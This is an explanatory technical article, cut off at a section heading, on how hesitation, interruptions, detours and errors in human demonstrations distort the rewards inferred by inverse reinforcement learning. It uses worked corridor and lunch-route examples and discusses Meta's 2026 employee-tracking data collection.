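# How demonstrator hesitation, interruption and inefficiency distort values inferred from behavior

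## What is recorded, and what is inferred from it

In learning from demonstrations, engineers record people doing a task and train a program on the recordings instead of writing rules for the task. Some of these programs copy the behavior. Others infer what the person was trying to achieve, which is more promising because a machine built to pursue the right aim can do so in situations nobody has demonstrated. This inference usually assumes that people mostly do what gets them what they want. That is generally reasonable, but people also stop to think, answer the phone, take wrong turns and struggle with bad tools. A program that treats every second of this as a choice will infer wants they do not have.

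One large effort to collect such recordings began in April 2026, when Meta told its US employees that it would put tracking software on their work computers. The software captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Meta calls it the Model Capability Initiative, and it runs only on designated apps and websites, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements*. The company wants the data for agents, programs that operate a computer on a person's behalf and that still have trouble with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, looked forward to agents that would "primarily do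 the work" while people supervised and corrected them. He also told staff that they could not opt out.

The recording lasted about two months. Meta halted it on 22 June, after private conversations and performance data turned out to be readable by anyone at the company, as Stan (2026) reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap the program. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that in mid-September the program was suspended but not cancelled, and that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data it collected.

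Meta's memo told staff that they could help "by just doing their daily work", which makes these recordings harder to interpret than most. Nobody sets the task, so the recordings contain whatever staff happened to do that day. Researchers usually have more control. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), a comparison of people and agents at office tasks, the team hired three professionals for each task and let them use any software they liked. *OpenCUA* (2025), an open framework for computer-using agents, has people record themselves on their own machines, review and edit the recording, and submit it with a description of the goal. The description at least identifies what the person was trying to do. Editing can help, but someone who cuts out a mistake also removes evidence that the task makes that mistake likely.

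The other main source is the remote-controlled robot. An operator moves a controller, the robot follows, and the system stores the camera images and the commands. In *Vision in Action* (2025), for instance, the operator wears a virtual-reality headset and steers two robot arms and a moving neck, so the recording also captures where the operator looks while working. Because the operator acts through the machine, the recording includes the machine's delays and limits as well as the operator's own.

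### A corridor and a door

In a simple example, a person stands in a corridor and wants to go through a door four paces away. The *state* is the person's distance from the door, which starts at 4 and ends at 0. At each tick of a clock, the person takes one *action*, which is to step forward, step back or stay put. A *demonstration* is the recorded sequence of states and actions, and the *demonstrator* is the person whose behavior it records. The *reward function* gives each state or action a numerical score that represents what the person wants. Here each tick scores −1 and reaching the door scores 10.

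A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose one walker always steps forward, while a hesitant walker steps forward with probability 1/2 at each tick and otherwise stays put. The *value function* gives the total reward to expect from a state onward under a given policy. From four paces away, the first walker takes four ticks and loses 1 point for each, so the value is 10 − 4 = 6. The hesitant walker needs two ticks per pace on average, so the value is 10 − 8 = 2. Both want the same thing equally, but the values differ because a value depends on how someone will behave as well as on where they stand. This is easy to forget when a program has learned its values from hesitant people.

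The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in that state. With r for the reward, V for the value, s for the present state and s′ for the state that the action leads to,

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

For the hesitant walker at four paces, the current state has a value of 2. Stepping forward gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state with a value of 4, so its advantage is −1 + 4 − 2 = +1. The advantage of staying put is −1 + 2 − 2 = −1. For the straight walker, stepping forward has an advantage of 0 because that walker always steps forward.

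A real recording of a typical computer task contains thousands of tiny events, too many to train on, so engineers condense them. *OpenCUA*'s software merges each run of scrolling into a single action and pairs each action with a representative frame of the screen video. Similar processing in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* cut the average recording from 5,831 actions to 981. The recorder in *Work2Skill* (2026), a system that turns demonstrations into written instructions for agents, groups timestamped events into clicks, drags, scrolls and hotkeys, and keeps the surrounding video for later inspection.

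Choices like these determine how much of the data a pause takes up, even before anyone has chosen a learning method. The recorder in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* takes a screenshot whenever the worker does something, so a worker who reads for a minute without touching the mouse adds no states. A robot that stores ten camera frames a second would record the same minute as 600 nearly identical states.

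### Reward, progress or policy

Suppose the recording shows the demonstrator in the corridor taking two paces forward, standing still for three ticks two paces from the door, then taking two more paces and going through. This takes seven ticks, when four would have been enough. A learner can extract three different things from the recording.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behavior, meaning a set of scores under which the behavior makes sense. Most versions assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, which is called the noisy-rational model. Under that assumption, if a demonstrator stays in one spot for three time steps, this counts as evidence that the spot is rewarding, and the inferred reward there may rise.

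A model can estimate the value of the current state, or just how far along the task is, without inferring what the person wants. A common way to train such a model is to label each state with the number of time steps left until success. If a person pauses two paces from a door for three time steps before walking on, that spot gets four labels, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and only the 2 is right for someone who keeps walking.

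Alternatively, a learner can use *behavior cloning*, which trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions directly. The demonstrator acted four times at that spot and stayed put three times, so a faithful copy will stay put there with probability 3/4.

Engineers use these products for different purposes, and the same three-tick pause causes a different problem in each. The copied policy pauses in this corridor too. The progress estimate puts the spot further from the door than it is, which matters when a program uses the estimate to choose between actions or to decide which recordings are worth learning from. The reward is the easiest product to reuse elsewhere, and people infer rewards in order to use them in buildings the demonstrator never entered. Any error in the reward carries over to the new building, where there may be nobody who remembers the pause that caused it.

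### Five kinds of inefficiency

A demonstration is inefficient when it takes more time or more actions than an observer thinks the task requires. Five kinds of inefficiency matter here.

| Kind | What happens in the recording | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Time passes and the state stays the same | Standing still two paces from the door |
| Slow execution | The right actions in the right order, at less than the possible speed | Shuffling, so that each pace takes two ticks |
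| Detour | The person reaches the goal by a longer way than necessary | Going back to a window first, then to the door |
| Interruption by another task | A stretch of behavior serves some other goal, then the first task resumes | Turning back to help a colleague, then setting off again |
| Error followed by recovery | An action sets the task back and later actions repair it | Walking past the door and turning round |

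Each of these may result from thinking, a poor interface, a false belief, a competing goal or a real preference. For a pause, the natural first guess is thinking, as when a clerk reads a dialog box before clicking. When someone is operating a robot, the interface is at least as plausible a cause. In trials on a humanoid robot, *HuMiT* (2026) compared its own control system with two slower-responding ones and found that the lag in those two made the operator pause and correct after each motion. The person in the corridor may also have stopped because they wrongly believed the door was locked, wanted to glance at a message, or liked the view from there.

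Slow execution can come entirely from the equipment. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), 16 participants guided an eye-surgery instrument by hand and by remote control. The remote-controlled trials took about three times as long, although the instrument followed a path about a fifth shorter. Much of the difference came from the robot, whose joints could not exceed 1.5 degrees or 1.5 millimeters per second without losing accuracy. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) reports that every extra 100 milliseconds of delay in a robot's gripper adds about 200 milliseconds to a simple pick-and-place, because the arm waits once for the gripper to close and once for it to open. Slowness can also reflect a preference, as when someone carrying a full cup walks slowly to avoid spilling it on the carpet. But people are also slow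 when they are beginners working out each move, when a conversation distracts them, or when they wrongly think the floor is wet.

Detours are common in the behavior that Meta wanted to record. For example, an employee opens a menu and then a submenu to reach a command that has a keyboard shortcut. The employee may believe there is no shortcut, or find it awkward to type on their keyboard. They may also want to review the options before deciding, need a second command from the same menu, or simply prefer menus.

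An interruption by another task involves a competing goal by definition, but it can have different causes, such as a request from the boss, a program that forces its window to the front, a message that only looks urgent, or boredom with the spreadsheet. Thinking can also look like an interruption, since an employee who leaves the spreadsheet for a web browser may be looking up a number to put in it. The recorder may miss the other task entirely. Meta's software ran only on listed apps, and from June employees could switch it off for up to half an hour to deal with something sensitive. Time spent in an unlisted app or with the software off would leave a gap in the log that looks like a pause.

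Many errors come from the interface. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* explains that when a robot responds late, operators misjudge where it is, overshoot, wait for the picture to catch up and then steer back. False beliefs cause other errors, such as trying the wrong door, and a distracting second task causes slips. Some apparent errors are ways of finding something out, as when a person presses an unfamiliar button to see what it does and then undoes the result. A person in a hurry may also accept a few slips to save time.

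The kinds can be hard to tell apart. Suppose someone walks three paces past the door and comes back. This is an error followed by recovery if they missed the door, a detour if they like to look at the pictures further down, and an interruption if they had to give somebody a message. The path is the same in all three cases, so an observer who labels the episode has already made an assumption about what the person was doing.

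### The delay without its cause

The eye-instrument experiment shows how little even a detailed log reveals about causes. Participants steered the instrument's angle for 38% of the trial time, moved it in or out for another 22%, and gave no active command of either kind for the remaining 40%. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* can only suggest that they spent that 40% looking and judging, preparing to switch from one control to the other, shifting the hand to a better position, or doing something else. The experimenters had set the task themselves and timed every press of the control, a median of 29 per trial, so they had far more information than a company has when it logs office work.

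Better instruments somewhat narrow the gap between what is recorded and what must be inferred. Researchers who study remote driving of robots usually measure the effect of a delayed connection by how far the robot strays from its path, how often it collides and how fast it goes. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) argues that none of these measures captures the operator's perception and thinking, and adds scalp-electrode recordings of brain activity. But even a clear sign of mental effort would not show what the person was weighing up, and ordinary demonstrations don't include such recordings.

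The three ticks of standing still in the corridor have at least three possible explanations. The person may enjoy the view enough to make up for the delay, in which case stopping loses nothing and a helpful machine should allow for it. The person may have been working out which door was the right one, and will walk straight through next time. Or the person may have wrongly thought the door was locked, and would have been glad to have a machine correct the mistake. Only the first explanation involves a different reward, but all three produce the same seven actions, so analyzing those actions alone cannot show which is correct.

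Collecting more recordings helps only when the causes of the pauses vary. One demonstrator's pause to sneeze will have little effect on what is inferred from fifty recordings, but if all fifty demonstrators use the same slow interface, they will all pause at the same point, and their agreement will look like strong evidence of a shared preference.

The learner's designer therefore has to assume a cause for the pause. Sometimes the assumption is explicit, as an equation for how people choose, but often it is implicit. A program that copies every recorded timestep treats the pause as part of the task, and so does a progress estimate that counts the pause as distance still to go.

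## How a pause changes the reward that is inferred

Inverse reinforcement learning began by assuming that demonstrators never make mistakes. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to recover a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", but found that too many reward functions fit. Someone who walks straight down the corridor is acting optimally if each tick subtracts 1 point, 5 points or a hundredth of a point, and also if every action is equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb for choosing among the candidates, favoring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

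This method fails if the walker pauses even once. A perfect walker would never stand still in an empty corridor if the reward function penalized time at all, so one pause in the recording rules out every reward function that does.

### Choices with noise

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement that the demonstrator be infallible. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. In their model, an action's probability rises exponentially with this number:

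P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person in state s, so the probabilities add up to 1. This is the noisy-rational model. Its *rationality parameter*, β, measures how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 the person chooses uniformly at random, and the choices approach perfection as β grows (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*).

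Ramachandran and Amir infer a reward by first assigning a prior probability to each candidate reward function. They multiply each prior by the probability of the recorded actions if that candidate were the demonstrator's true reward, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The average of the candidates, weighted by these new probabilities, can serve as the estimate.

The exponential form was chosen because it fits the idea that people favor better actions and because it is "easy to reason with". It also makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward rarer than those that lose little. It is now the most prominent model of behavior in the field, according to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025).

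A later justification comes from the cost of thinking. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a result by Ortega and Braun in which a person starts out indifferent between actions and spends effort to find the better ones. Let u be the equal starting probability of each action and p(a) the probability after thinking. Measure the effort by the relative entropy Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/u), which is zero when nothing has changed and grows as p settles on fewer actions. If a unit of effort costs 1/β points, the person does best by maximizing

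Σ p(a) Q(s, a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/u).

Setting the derivative for each p(a) to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, gives ln p(a) = β Q(s, a) + a constant, which is the noisy-rational formula. The argument suits someone who avoids the effort of weighing up every step, but it does not cover someone interrupted by a phone call.

Chan and colleagues prove that noisy-rational behavior can be far more informative about a reward than perfect behavior. A person who always walks on and always enters the better of two rooms shows a preference for saving time and for that room, but not how strong either preference is. If the person sometimes errs, the learner can infer the strength of these preferences from how often the errors occur. But the learner counts every pause as an error, so pauses also affect the size of the rewards it infers.

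### The price of a tick

In the corridor, leave out stepping back, so that the walker either moves or waits, and let each tick cost c points. Both actions use up a tick, but moving also saves one later because the door is now a pace nearer. So Q is higher for moving than for waiting by exactly c, and dividing one probability by the other gives

ln [P(move) / P(wait)] = βc.

The reward for reaching the door cancels out, so the inference depends only on the ratio of moves to waits. If 5% of the steps in a recording are waits, there are 19 moves to each wait, and βc = ln 19 = 2.94. If 20% are waits, βc = ln 4 = 1.39. The ratio determines only the product βc, so the person in the second recording might care less about time or choose less reliably. Ramachandran and Amir fix β in advance, which attributes the whole difference to c, so the extra pauses cut the inferred time penalty c by more than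 half.

Now suppose the recording contains ten moves and a phone call that lasts 20 ticks. The ratio of moves to waits is 1/2, and its logarithm gives an estimated cost of time of −0.69. A negative cost would make standing in the corridor forever the best plan, so a learner that allows only costs of zero or more sets the estimate to zero and infers that time has no cost to this person.

One call has so much influence because Ramachandran and Amir assume a policy that does not depend on what the person did a moment ago. The learner therefore multiplies the probabilities of the separate steps, and the call counts as 20 independent decisions not to move. For a walker who waits 5% of the time, the chance of 20 such decisions in a row is about 1 in 10²⁶, so almost any change to the reward explains the recording better. More data reduces the effect but does not remove it. When the learner also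 has a hundred ordinary ten-pace walks with 5% waits, the call still lowers βc from 2.94 to 2.63.

### The error spreads to other preferences

A designer who has the wrong time penalty can still infer which of two equally distant rooms a person prefers. Suppose the corridor ends in a fork, with rooms A and B equally far away, and the person picks A 80% of the time. The distances cancel, so β times the difference in reward between the rooms is ln 4 = 1.39. Pauses on the way to the fork do not change this figure.

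Waits change how much extra walking the preference for A appears to justify. A machine that fetches things for this person should go farther for A than for B by the difference in reward divided by the penalty for a step. With 5% waits, that is 1.39/2.94, or 0.47 extra steps. With 20% waits, it is 1.39/1.39, or 1.0. A therefore appears to justify about twice as much extra walking in the second recording, even though the person chose the rooms in the same proportions in both. After the phone call, the penalty for a step is zero, so the machine should walk any distance to reach A.

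Choosing a different β does not help, because β cancels in the division. A variant that Cundy and Filan describe, which computes Q assuming the person will keep making mistakes, does not help either. A walker who waits 20% of the time needs 1.25 ticks per pace, so being a pace ahead is worth 1.25c, and the learner infers an even lower cost per tick. For a machine that never pauses, A is then worth 1.25 extra steps based on the 20% recording and 0.50 based on the 5% recording.

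### Probabilities for whole paths

The other standard method assigns a probability to each complete path. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes a path by its feature counts, such as the miles of highway or the number of left turns, and takes its reward to be a weighted sum of those counts. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the average counts in the recordings. The method uses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the counts require. In that distribution, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

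The path model differs from the step-by-step model when routes branch. If two of three equally good routes share their first stretch, the step-by-step model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, giving 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others, while the path model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues point out that under the step-by-step model, the best route may not be the most probable.

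To fit the weights, the learner compares each feature's count in the recordings with the count its current weights predict. It raises the feature's weight if the recorded count is higher, lowers it if the recorded count is lower, and stops when the two counts match.

In the corridor the only feature is the number of ticks, and the fitted walker waits with probability exp(−c), where c is the cost per tick. The fitted c is 3.00 with 5% waits and 1.61 with 20%. The phone call lowers it to 0.41, but no longer to zero, because at zero cost the probabilities of ever longer paths would have no finite sum. Room A is then worth 0.46, 0.86 and 3.4 extra steps in the three recordings. The error is smaller than before, but it has the same direction and cause.

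Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles, but their model left out most of the drivers' pauses. They treated any sufficiently long stop as the end of a trip. Each state was a stretch of road and each action a turn at an intersection, so waiting at a red light did not count as an action. They also discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. Their later paper, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, explains that they used the expected time on each stretch of road in the cost function, instead of the actual time, because many random outside factors affect the actual time. Leaving out pauses works when stopping is never part of what the designer wants to learn, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that must learn to wait for a gripper to close.

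### Standing next to something

Many reward functions include a term for being near an object. Suppose a painting hangs two paces from the door, at the spot where the demonstrator in the earlier recording stood still for three ticks, and the reward function adds w points for each tick spent beside it. Suppose also that demonstrators average four ticks there and wait on 5% of ticks elsewhere, so that c = 3.00. With w = 0, the path model predicts about 1.05 ticks beside the painting. This is below the recorded average of four, so the learner raises w until the prediction matches, at w = 2.71.

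A tick beside the painting now carries a penalty of 0.29 points, against 3.00 anywhere else. In a new building, a machine that plans with this reward will walk ten paces past paintings to avoid one pace along a bare wall. If the reward had no term for the painting, the three ticks would have lowered the penalty for time everywhere. A single recording with seven ticks for four paces fits c = 0.85. So the list of features, which an engineer may have written before seeing any data, determines whether the pause looks like a liking for paintings or a lack of hurry.

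Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that methods that maximize the probability of the recorded demonstrations tend to give higher rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often, even when it was not the best thing to do.

Lingering sometimes expresses a preference. *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019) tests the idea that people look longer at objects that matter to their goal. Adding the relative time spent looking at each object to Bayesian IRL improved the policy the robot learned. But in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), pauses and small movements in expert recordings often occurred where the task required precision. An operator who slows down before inserting a peg wants the peg in the hole, so inferring a reward for hovering near the hole would teach the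 robot the wrong behavior.

A learner may also find no reward that fits the behavior. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a driving simulation with 100 recordings of a driver with limited attention. The researchers gave the learner the true reward and let it add any extra reward it needed to explain the driving, but rewards alone still could not capture the behavior.

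### Allowing for inattention

The simplest repair is to let a pause come from a separate process that has nothing to do with the reward. On a fraction ε of ticks the person is inattentive and stands still. On the rest, the person chooses as before:

P(wait) = ε + (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(βc))

Researchers who measure perception have long used mixtures of this kind. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* assumes that on 2% of trials people are inattentive or press the wrong key, and answer yes or no with equal probability. The model's predicted accuracy is therefore only 99%, even for an unmistakable stimulus. Without this allowance for lapses, a few slips on easy trials would distort the estimate of what the person can see.

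In the corridor, the repair works if the learner knows ε. Suppose the person in the 20% recording waits on 5% of attentive ticks, like the other walker, and the remaining pauses are due to inattention. Then ε is 15.8%, and the inferred value of room A returns to 0.47 steps. If the learner assumes a different ε, it infers a different value from the same recording.

| Assumed inattention (ε) | Waits among attentive ticks | βc | Extra steps that A is worth |
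|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 2.08 | 0.67 |
| 15.8% | 5% | 2.94 | 0.47 |
| 19% | 1.2% | 4.38 | 0.32 |

Every row predicts exactly 20% waits, so the learner cannot tell from the proportion of waits which row is right. It needs outside evidence about how often the person's mind wanders. *Psychophysical measurements in children* makes the same point about perception experiments, where nobody can tell from the answers alone which errors came from inattention. Experimenters therefore use *catch trials*, which are so easy that any error must be a lapse. In the corridor, the equivalent would be a moment when no attentive person would wait, such as when the door is about to close.

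Catch trials give only a rough estimate of the lapse rate. In *Psychophysics with children*, each participant had 16. Most made no errors, but a single error raised a child's estimated lapse rate from zero to 12.5%. In the table, a change of that size can alter the value of room A by more than half. The method also assumes that people lapse equally often on easy and hard trials, but someone who sees a door closing will probably pay more attention than usual.

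The title of one study of choices based on flashes and beeps, *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, suggests that people or animals sometimes appear inattentive when they are trying things out. A person in the corridor who stops to listen at a door may also be exploring. Treating that stop as inattention protects the estimate of c but discards evidence that the person wanted information.

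The mixture also treats each lapse as independent of the one before, but lapses may come in runs, so this assumption suits a brief slip better than a 20-tick phone call. In data from 123 mice, *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* finds two engaged states and two disengaged ones, with recent choices and rewards helping to predict the switches between them. A learner can allow for runs of lapses by giving the person a hidden state, attentive or inattentive, with one probability of losing attention and another of regaining it. The phone call then counts as one lapse instead of 20, but the model doesn't represent any goal the person had during the call.

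Even this version gets the lengths of pauses wrong. When the chance of coming back is the same at every tick, the most common pause lasts one tick and longer ones become steadily rarer. But many activities have a typical length. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of brushing one's teeth, which might take 90 seconds, give or take 15. They left modeling such durations as an open challenge for their method.

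### Estimating how far to trust each action

The mixture model requires ε to be known in advance or measured. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, instead have the learner infer which actions to ignore. They replace the single β with a separate reliability between 0 and 1 for each demonstrated action. An action with reliability 1 follows the noisy-rational model. If the reliability is 0, the demonstrator was equally likely to take any action whatever the reward, so the learner gets no information about the reward from the action it observed.

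With so many free parameters, the learner could dismiss any behavior that doesn't fit its guess as unreliable. Zheng and colleagues prevent this with a prior that strongly favors reliabilities near 1 but penalizes very low ones only moderately. This fits *sparse* noise, where most behavior is sound and a little is badly wrong. The learner guesses a reward, uses it to estimate each action's reliability, estimates the reward again giving less weight to unreliable actions, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

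The first test of the method used simulated walkers in a grid, with 10% of the paths made highly erratic. The method recovered the rewards more accurately than ordinary Bayesian IRL or a version whose prior gave less weight to very low reliabilities. The second test used more than 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen. In the training data, 10% of the trips were either without a passenger or obvious detours labeled by hand. The method was better than the other methods at predicting ordinary passenger trips and at identifying empty taxis.

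These are good results for recordings that are bad throughout. In the grid experiments, Zheng and colleagues gave each path a single reliability, so a recording with a phone call in the middle would lose its ten useful moves along with the 20 waits. Giving each action its own reliability would avoid that, but 20 bad steps out of 30 are hardly sparse, and neither are pauses that a slow interface causes in every recording.

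The designer also supplies knowledge through the prior. Zheng and colleagues tuned the prior's strength by hand and found that detection of the empty taxis could get worse when it tolerated too little noise. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (2021) copies behavior instead of inferring a reward. It learns a weight for each demonstration, but someone must first specify the minimum number of demonstrations to trust.

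Kim and colleagues replace the model of how people choose with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behavior. The learner keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. In the corridor, the phone call wastes 20 ticks, which loses the caller 20c points, where c is the penalty per tick. If the designer declares that the caller may have lost up to 60 points, the recording rules out only penalties above 3 points per tick. The recording no longer pushes the estimate of c toward zero, but it doesn't show that c is above zero either. A reward that is the same everywhere still satisfies the limits, so Kim and colleagues need further rules to choose among the remaining reward functions. They prove that maximum-entropy estimates can stay wrong by a fixed amount on data where the error of their own method becomes arbitrarily small. The proof requires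 the declared limits to be true. Setting a true limit for the phone call requires knowing roughly how many points the caller lost to the delay, which is what the learner was trying to find out.

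## Detours, and models of a demonstrator's limits

A detour is harder for a learner to dismiss as lost time than a pause is, because it leads somewhere and the learner may conclude that the person wanted to go there. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, show that a detour can have many other explanations. They use a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice sets out along the shortest route to the cafe, but turns off on the way and eats at the farther donut branch. This is inefficient whatever she wanted, because the other branch was closer to her starting point and she never reached the cafe. Beth starts from the same place and eats at the cafe, but takes a longer route that avoids the donuts.

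A noisy-rational learner can attribute these routes only to preferences or to random error. But Alice may not have known about the nearer branch, or she may have wanted a salad until she got close to the donuts. Beth may enjoy a long walk. She may have headed for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the cafe, or she may have known that she could not walk past the donut shop without going in. Either of them may also have failed to work out a better route.

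The right help depends on the cause, as with the pause in the corridor. If Alice gave in to temptation, she might prefer a machine that orders her a salad before she leaves.

### A change of mind on the way to lunch

One model of temptation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of a future reward by 1 + k × delay, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, and Alice values a donut at 10 points and a salad at 18. The donut shop is three steps away, and the cafe is two steps beyond it.

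| Steps to the donut | Steps to the salad | Donut's present value | Salad's present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

Alice sets out for the salad, but one step before the shop she starts to prefer the donut, although she has learned nothing new. This could not happen under *exponential discounting*, which multiplies a reward by the same factor for every step of delay, so each step forward would raise both values in the same proportion. Skalse and Abate cite proofs that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

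A noisy-rational learner that doesn't model discounting infers that Alice prefers donuts. Every step up to the shop brings her closer to both meals, so the only evidence of which she prefers is that she takes the donut at the shop. If walking loses her points, the salad could still be slightly better, but not by enough to justify two more steps. The inference gets stronger each time Alice repeats the walk.

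A learner that models temptation draws a weaker conclusion from the same choice. At the shop, Alice divides the salad's value by 3, so she would take a 10-point donut over any salad worth less than 30 points. If the learner also has evidence that she set out for the salad, it can infer that the salad is worth more than 15 points, because a sixth of the salad's value exceeded a quarter of the donut's when she set out. In the town that Evans and colleagues describe, Alice passes up the nearer donut branch, which is some evidence that she set out for the salad.

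These limits depend on k. If k is 0.25, the same behavior implies that the salad is worth between 12.9 and 15 points. A learner that doesn't know how impatient Alice is must therefore infer k together with the values of the meals.

Beth's detour makes sense with the original numbers. Suppose another road reaches the cafe in six steps without passing the donut shop. If Beth knows that she will give in to the donut on the short road, she is choosing at the start between a donut at 2.5 and a salad at 18/7, or 2.57, so she takes the longer road. Evans and colleagues call people who predict their own changes of mind, like Beth, *sophisticated*, and people who don't, like Alice, *naive*. A noisy-rational learner would treat Beth's extra step as an error or as a sign that she likes something along the longer road.

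The same reward can thus produce different recordings, depending on how people handle their own impatience. In an example from Skalse and Abate, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1 now, exercising gives −16 one step later, and the benefits give 30 a step after that. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, but once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive person buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated person doesn't buy it, and a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan, buys it and exercises.

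To allow for all this, Evans and colleagues' learner infers the values of the meals together with the person's beliefs about which places are open, the type of discounting, k and the amount of noise. It calculates the probability of the recorded route under each combination on a grid of possible settings. This is feasible in a small town, but the number of combinations grows quickly as traits are added. Ten settings for each of five traits would give 100,000 combinations, and the learner has to compute how a person would plan under each one.

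### How people interpret the same routes

Evans and colleagues tested whether people make similar inferences. They told 120 participants that the walker knew the town, and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In a second experiment, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, and more of them mentioned false beliefs or preferences than temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation produces these routes only if the values of the meals fall within a narrow range.

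In a third experiment, 50 people saw one person make three trips, two ending at the donut shop and one at the cafe. 54% of them inferred that the person preferred the cafe, and the model gave this a probability of 59%. A version of the model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so participants may have been evenly split. But if people assumed that others prefer whatever they choose most often, a clear majority would have answered donuts.

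Agreement with human judges does not show that an inference is correct, because the judges are guessing too. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for further work.

Even unlimited recordings of Alice's behavior may leave her preference unclear. Suppose her only decision is whether to stop at the donut shop or walk on. With k = 1, an 18-point salad two steps away has a present value of 6 at the shop. She would make the same choices if the salad were worth nothing and she got 6 points of satisfaction at the moment she resisted the donut. Without discounting, the 18-point salad beats the 10-point donut, but the 6 points do not. A machine meant to give Alice what she would choose without her impatience therefore can't tell which lunch to order.

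Skalse and Abate prove that nearly every environment has this problem. For any reward that a hyperbolic discounter might have, another reward produces the same behavior but calls for a different policy once the discounting is removed. Evans and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by specifying, before the learner sees any data, that only restaurants can give rewards, which rules out satisfaction from resisting a donut.

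### Wrong beliefs about the controls

Some detours come from false beliefs about what an action will do. An operator who thinks a robot arm moves more slowly than it does will overshoot and have to come back, even though each command made sense given that belief. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, put such beliefs into the likelihood. They keep the noisy-rational formula but calculate the value of an action from the outcomes the person expects:

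Q(s, a) = Σ B(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here B is the probability that the person assigns to each next state s′, R is the reward, γ is a discount factor, and V is the value of the next state for someone who will keep choosing noisily. Ordinary IRL uses the true probabilities in place of B.

Many beliefs can explain the same behavior, so Reddy and colleagues first learn the person's beliefs, B, from tasks whose rewards are already known. With only one task, the learner could explain any behavior by supposing that the person expected every action to lead straight to the goal. Using several tasks with different goals prevents this, because one set of beliefs has to fit them all. The learner can also assume that people expect only outcomes that some available action could really produce.

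This takes more computation than ordinary IRL because the learner must fit a value function for each training task along with the beliefs. When there are infinitely many states, Reddy and colleagues enforce the equation only at a random sample of them, and they describe the person's beliefs with at most seven numbers.

In a simulated grid, beliefs learned this way let maximum-entropy IRL recover rewards that it otherwise got wrong. Learning beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

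The experiment with people tested whether a program could use the inferred beliefs to help twelve participants play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft by firing its thrusters. Their play made most sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. The program then replaced each command with the one that would produce the movement the player seemed to expect, and players landed successfully more often and crashed less.

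This is good evidence that the method can help people, but weaker evidence that it correctly identified their beliefs. The assistance also reduced the average speed by 30%, and a slower spacecraft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. Reddy and colleagues point out that people who know the true physics may still plan with a simpler version to save effort.

### Plans that stop short

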